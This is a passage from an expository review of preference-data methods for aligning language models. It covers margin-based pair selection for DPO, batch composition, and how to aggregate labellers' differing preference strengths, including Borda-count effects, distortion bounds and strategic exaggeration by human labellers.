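Part of the disagreement arises because a gap from a separate reward model and a gap from the policy measure different things. A large gap from a reward model suggests that the preference is clear. A small gap from the policy suggests that it has not learned the preference yet. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two in a score they call alignment potential:

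alignment potential = |reward model's gap| − |policy's implicit gap|

If the reward model's gap for a medical correction is 5, the pair scores 4.5 when the policy's implicit gap is 0.5, and 0.5 when the policy's gap is 4.5. Training on the top 40% of pairs by this score gave better results than selecting by either gap alone, with both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. Because the policy's gap is scaled by β, the ranking depends mostly on the reward model when β is very low and mostly on the policy when β is very high.

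The absolute values protect against wrong labels. In one pair, the reward model preferred an incorrect answer by 6.2 while the policy preferred the correct one by 5.5. The pair scores 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. Without absolute values, it would score 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average under that formula. But if the policy preferred a lethal answer by 5.5 and the reward model correctly preferred the safe one by 6.2, the pair would also score 0.7. The method therefore gives low scores to the policy's most confident mistakes, which would come first if pairs were ranked by importance.

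Other studies fit this explanation less well. *Less is More* (2025) combines gaps from external reward models with the implicit gap of a small model trained on a sample of the data, and downgrades a pair if any source gives it a low gap. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) presents a theorem that DPO converges faster on pairs with large gaps in both reward and the policy's own probabilities, if the two agree. *RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) also uses the policy's probabilities, but it removes some pairs with small gaps instead of seeking them out. It deletes pairs whose gap was negative before training and fell further during a trial run, and keeps only some of those whose gap stayed small.

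| Study | Source of the gap | Pairs favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Reward model trained on the same pairs | Large gaps |
| *Finding the Sweet Spot* | Reward scores for sampled responses | Large but not extreme gaps |
| *Less is More* | External reward models and a small DPO model | Large gaps from every source |
| Qi and colleagues | Separate model with preference training | Small or negative gaps |
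| Huang and colleagues | External reward model and the policy | Large external gap, small policy gap |
| Ru and colleagues | The policy before and after a trial run | All but small or worsening gaps |

The source of the gap explains why one study can favour large external gaps while another favours small policy gaps. It doesn't explain Qi and colleagues' result, because their scoring model has already been trained on preferences and is separate from the model they train, much like an external reward model. It also doesn't explain why Ru and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion using the policy's own probabilities.

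Label quality could explain some of what remains. Lin and colleagues and Ru and colleagues worked mainly with HH-RLHF, whose human labels are noisy, so a small gap there often indicates a labelling mistake. Three of Qi and colleagues' four datasets are synthetic, and their labels may be more consistent, which would make hard pairs safer to learn from. However, the fourth, SHP, uses human votes, and no study in the table varied label noise while holding the rest of the method fixed. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) criticises earlier methods for treating quality as a property of the data alone, when a pair's usefulness also depends on the model, the training settings and the objective.

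None of the gaps in the table are based on people's statements of how much they cared. These studies therefore test how informative and reliable comparisons are, but almost never how important they are. A filter could improve the average win rate while removing the few comparisons that prevent the most serious errors.

### Gaps within a batch

A developer can also weight every comparison equally and change only which ones the model sees together. Ru and colleagues sorted pairs into training batches in three ways, so that the gaps within each batch were similar, random or as varied as possible. They trained four small models with DPO on pairs from HH-RLHF. The table gives each trained model's length-adjusted win rate against its version before preference training, as judged by GPT-4o.

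| Model | Similar gaps | Random batches | Varied gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 49.7% | 54.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 49.7% | 50.0% | 53.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 56.7% | 57.1% | 59.2% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 54.7% | 55.8% | 59.7% |

Batches with varied gaps did best every time. Each such batch resembles the whole dataset, so successive updates should move the model in more consistent directions. The loss curve was also steadier than for batches with similar gaps.

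The size of the effect is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Gaps in random batches already vary, and the sorting algorithm increased their variance within batches by only 7–8%. Making the gaps similar removed about 97% of that variance. Yet for three of the four models, the small increase changed the win rate more than the large reduction did. The unadjusted win rates have standard errors of nearly 2 points, so chance may account for part of the difference between random and varied batches.

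The gaps may also have little to do with preference. Ru and colleagues use the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, without subtracting the starting model's values or dividing by length, so length strongly affects it, as it does ChARM's margin. The variance within random batches is around 19,000, which means a typical spread of nearly 140. Differences that large probably reflect length more than quality, so the varied batches may have helped by mixing pairs with different length gaps. Sorting the batches by length alone would test this.

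## How should the strong preferences of different people be combined?

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B by 1 unit of utility, and the other 40% prefer B by 5 units. If everyone picks the response they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and a reward model trained on the pooled labels scores A higher. But B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units.

The second answer assumes that one person's unit is worth as much as another's. If a unit for B's supporters were worth less than 0.3 of a unit for A's supporters, average utility would favour A too.

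### Comparing one person's units with another's

A person's choices, even between gambles, determine their utilities only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant. The multiplier doesn't matter for a single developer, but when a group's utilities are averaged, multiplying one member's utilities by ten gives that member ten times as much influence. *Efficient allocation with ordinal preference intensities* (2020) points out that rescaling preserves comparisons of utility differences between people only if everyone's multiplier is the same. The choices two people make for themselves don't reveal how their utilities should be scaled relative to each other.

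Giving everyone the same rating scale doesn't make their ratings comparable. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, describe a scale from 0 to 100 on which one annotator scores between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. If both rate the same two responses, the difference in level cancels out, but a difference in spread does not, so an annotator who uses the whole scale has ten times the influence of one whose ratings span ten points. Real annotators do differ in this way. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, the share of ratings at either end of the scale (1 or 5) ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another. We can't tell from the ratings whether the second annotator felt more strongly or just preferred to use the ends of the scale.

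### What the common fixes assume

One fix is to divide each annotator's strengths by their standard deviation. Another is to give everyone the same budget of points to spread over all their comparisons. To compare these fixes, suppose each person in the opening example judges ten comparisons, including A against B, and that their preferences for first and second responses balance out. A's supporters have a strength of 1 on all ten. B's supporters have a strength of either 5 on all ten, or 5 on A against B and 1 on the other nine. The table gives the total weight behind A and B for every 100 people.

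| Rule | B's supporters care more about everything | B's supporters care more about this comparison only |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 60 to 40 | 60 to 40 |
| Raw strengths | 60 to 200 | 60 to 200 |
| Divided by standard deviation | 60 to 40 | 60 to 108 |
| Budget of 10 points | 60 to 40 | 60 to 143 |

Both fixes assume that everyone has the same amount at stake overall. Someone who relies on a chatbot for medical advice may really care five times as much about every answer as someone idly trying it out, and standardising removes that difference. It keeps only the differences in how much each person cares about one comparison relative to their others.

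The result also depends on which comparisons each annotator judges. If one annotator sees only medical errors worth 100 and another sees only style fixes worth 0.2, both end up with standardised strengths of 1. This removes the difference in importance that the strengths were collected to measure, just as GRPO removes differences in scale between prompts when it divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. Assigning prompts to annotators at random makes this problem less likely.

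Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's stated amounts by that labeller's standard deviation. They justify this with their theorem that multiplying all rewards by a constant doesn't change which model is best. But the theorem is about one preference relation and one constant, and using a different constant for each labeller changes how much they count relative to one another. Whitfill and Slocum's defence is that they are only trying to estimate the developer's preferences, not to combine different people's. Removing differences in scale makes sense if labellers are just a means of measuring what the developer wants, because those differences are then measurement error. But if labellers are users with interests of their own, some of the differences are real differences in preference strength, which the method should measure.

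Ethayarajh and Jurafsky doubt that standardising works even as a correction for scale, since scores need not be normally distributed. They cite a 2003 proof that averaging is sound if everyone agrees on which outcomes are best and worst and on the utility of each of those two outcomes. In machine translation, a correct and an incorrect reference translation might serve as the best and worst outcomes. Open-ended conversation has no such references, and people who disagree about A and B may well disagree about the best and worst responses too.

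ResponseRank can rank each annotator's comparisons separately by preference strength, but Kaufmann and colleagues still train one reward model on all the rankings. If a passionate annotator and an indifferent one rank their comparisons in the same order, the method treats them as if they cared equally.

Money is an imperfect common unit for preference strength because a dollar is worth less to someone who has many. With logarithmic utility, a person with ten times the wealth would pay about ten times as much for the same small improvement. Suppose A's supporters are richer and would pay $10 for their 1 unit of utility, while B's supporters would pay $5 for their 5 units. Per 100 people, the payments favour A by $600 to $200. Whitfill and Slocum rule this out by assuming that utility is linear in money. Dividing each labeller's payments by their standard deviation would remove the effect of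 wealth, but also real differences in how much people care.

### What pooled comparisons optimise

Most developers use none of these corrections and pool the labels. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained on pooled labels ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any response.

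The Borda counts of A and B depend on which other responses are in the dataset. Suppose there is a third response, C. A's supporters rank the three A, B, C, and B's supporters rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B now has the highest score, although most people still prefer A to B and nobody has changed their mind about the two. The Borda count happens to agree with average utility here, because B's supporters put A last. But the Borda count would give the same result if they thought A was only slightly worse than C.

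Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count replaces each person's utility for a response with the response's percentile in that person's ranking of all the responses. Pooling is therefore another way of putting everyone on the same scale. It tends to give too little weight to extreme utilities, because a dangerous response can't rank lower than last, however bad it is.

The paper's example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, aid for low-income students. Training on their labels makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which is slightly more convenient for most users and very costly for the few who need the money. The learned ranking is sure to match average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response.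 Here the distributions differ, because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about other advice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always determine from comparisons alone which response has the higher average utility, even with unlimited comparisons. Their result applies to a single prompt that many people judge. Whitfill and Slocum prove a similar result about one developer's trade-offs between prompts.

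### How much average utility can be lost

People's errors again make the problem less severe. If everyone in the opening example chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model of their own utilities, A's supporters pick A only 73% of the time, while B's supporters pick B 99.3% of the time. A then wins just 44% of the pooled comparisons, so the labels favour B. But the effect soon levels off. If B's supporters preferred B by 50 units instead of 5, A's share would barely change.

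Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much utility this levelling-off can cost. Their measure, distortion, is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by what the trained policy achieves, for the worst possible population. They consider one prompt, assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1, and give everyone the same choice rule, σ(λ × difference in utility). A higher λ means fewer errors. (The paper writes λ as β, but it has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.)

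When each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(λ/2) · (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

| λ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

More reliable annotators make the guarantee worse, because their choices reveal less about how strong their preferences are. The proof uses an example in which a small minority has a strong preference. At λ = 5, suppose 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 97.5% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The population's choices then split evenly between any two responses, so the data don't distinguish the special response from the others, even though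 its average value is about 2.5 times as high.

With a limit on KL divergence, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with λ, and so can DPO's, because the two are equivalent in this analysis. This happens when the dataset mostly compares responses A and B with a third response that the starting model almost never writes. The scores of A and B then depend mainly on how each does against that third response, even though the policy effectively has to choose between A and B.

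Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion with or without the KL limit. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in more than half of comparisons. Such a policy must win at least half of its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility. Because the logistic curve lies between two straight lines, this limits how far its average utility can fall below the highest.

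These are worst cases, and typical populations may lose much less. The results also depend heavily on the shared λ, which assumes that a given difference in utility produces the same error rate in everyone. This amounts to using errors as the common unit for comparing people's utilities, so a careless annotator would appear to have weak preferences.

### Giving people different answers

Some conflicts disappear if the policy can treat people differently. A chatbot that knows which group a user belongs to can give A to those who prefer it and B to the others. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the optimal distortion bound to every group in a list at once, even when the groups overlap. For groups whose members share a favourite response, distortion can approach 1, where 1 means no loss.

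One test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. Distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Coffee suits this approach because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's. The approach is less helpful for deciding whether a chatbot should explain how to make a weapon, because people care about the answers that others receive.

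### The incentive to exaggerate

If reporting a stronger preference gives people more influence, those who care about the outcome have a reason to exaggerate. With raw strengths, A's supporters lose by 60 to 200, but they would win by 240 to 200 if they each reported a strength of 4 instead of 1. B's supporters could then raise their own numbers. On a scale with a maximum, everyone would end up reporting the maximum, and the result would be 60 to 40 again.

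Standardising protects against people who inflate all their strengths equally, but not against people who inflate only one. An A supporter who reports 100 on this comparison and 1 on the other nine gets a standardised weight of 3.3 instead of 1. If every A supporter did this, they would beat the honest B supporters in the table's last column by 200 to 108. Even yes-or-no labels can reward dishonesty. In the three-response example, A's supporters could claim to prefer C to B, which would cut B's Borda count from 70% to 40% and make A the winner.

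*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who give only yes-or-no answers but answer as if they had values other than their own. In one example, the first labeller cares only about the first feature of a response, and the second labeller only about the second feature. Response A scores ½ on both features, and response B scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. If both label honestly, the algorithm picks A, with a total utility of 1. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the algorithm picks B, which raises their own utility from ½ to ¾ and lowers the second labeller's from ½ to 0.

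In the worst case, a single dishonest labeller can make an existing method's policy almost arbitrarily bad. Methods that prevent this completely can also perform badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers, any method under which honesty is always the best strategy may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average utility. The proof draws on a classic result that a voting rule under which honesty is always the best strategy must either follow one fixed voter's choice or choose between two fixed options.

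The paper proposes a compromise that estimates each labeller's values separately and takes the median for each feature. Exaggeration has little effect on a median, since a strength of 500 moves it no further than a strength of 5. The gain from lying shrinks as each labeller provides more data, if rewards are weighted sums of known features and the policy can adjust each feature independently. But the median ignores extreme strengths even when they are honest. In the opening example, the median person prefers A by 1, so A wins. The paper's guarantee of good average utility relies on the median being close to the mean, and in this example the two favour different options.

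All of this assumes that labellers care about the policy and know how their answers affect it. Paid contractors may do neither, so exaggeration is a more serious worry when feedback comes from users or organised groups.

### Equal votes or equal interests?

Equal votes don't require anyone to compare utilities between people, and when there are only two options, nobody gains by lying. They also prevent the wealthy, the dramatic and the fanatical from counting for more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues, despite their Pell Grant example, warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. One can also defend equal votes by arguing that people are entitled to an equal say because they are persons, however strongly they feel.

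Those who would count intensity reply that equal votes also rest on a judgement about how much people's interests matter, because they give one student's need to pay for college the same weight as another's mild boredom. Treating people as equals could instead mean giving equal weight to equal interests, so larger interests would count for more. The vote is also rarely democratic, because annotators are seldom a representative sample of the people a model will affect.

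Part of this disagreement is about measurement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes the rule a system uses to combine preferences from the standard that makes an outcome right. A developer could believe that intensity matters morally and still use equal votes, because the available measures of intensity are too easy to distort. The same developer could give serious medical errors extra weight based on independent evidence of harm, without asking anyone how strongly they feel.

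Equal votes can also reflect which of a person's preferences are stronger. If people vote between whole models instead of single responses, someone who cares more about the medical correction than about both style fixes will vote for the medically better model. Whitfill and Slocum warn that a labeller might take weeks to decide between two real models. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose a quicker method, which shows annotators a limited sample from two systems and asks how likely they are to prefer one to the other. In a 2022 test on stories by people and by versions of GPT-3, this method recovered all five of the preferences the researchers expected, while averaging five-point ratings recovered two.
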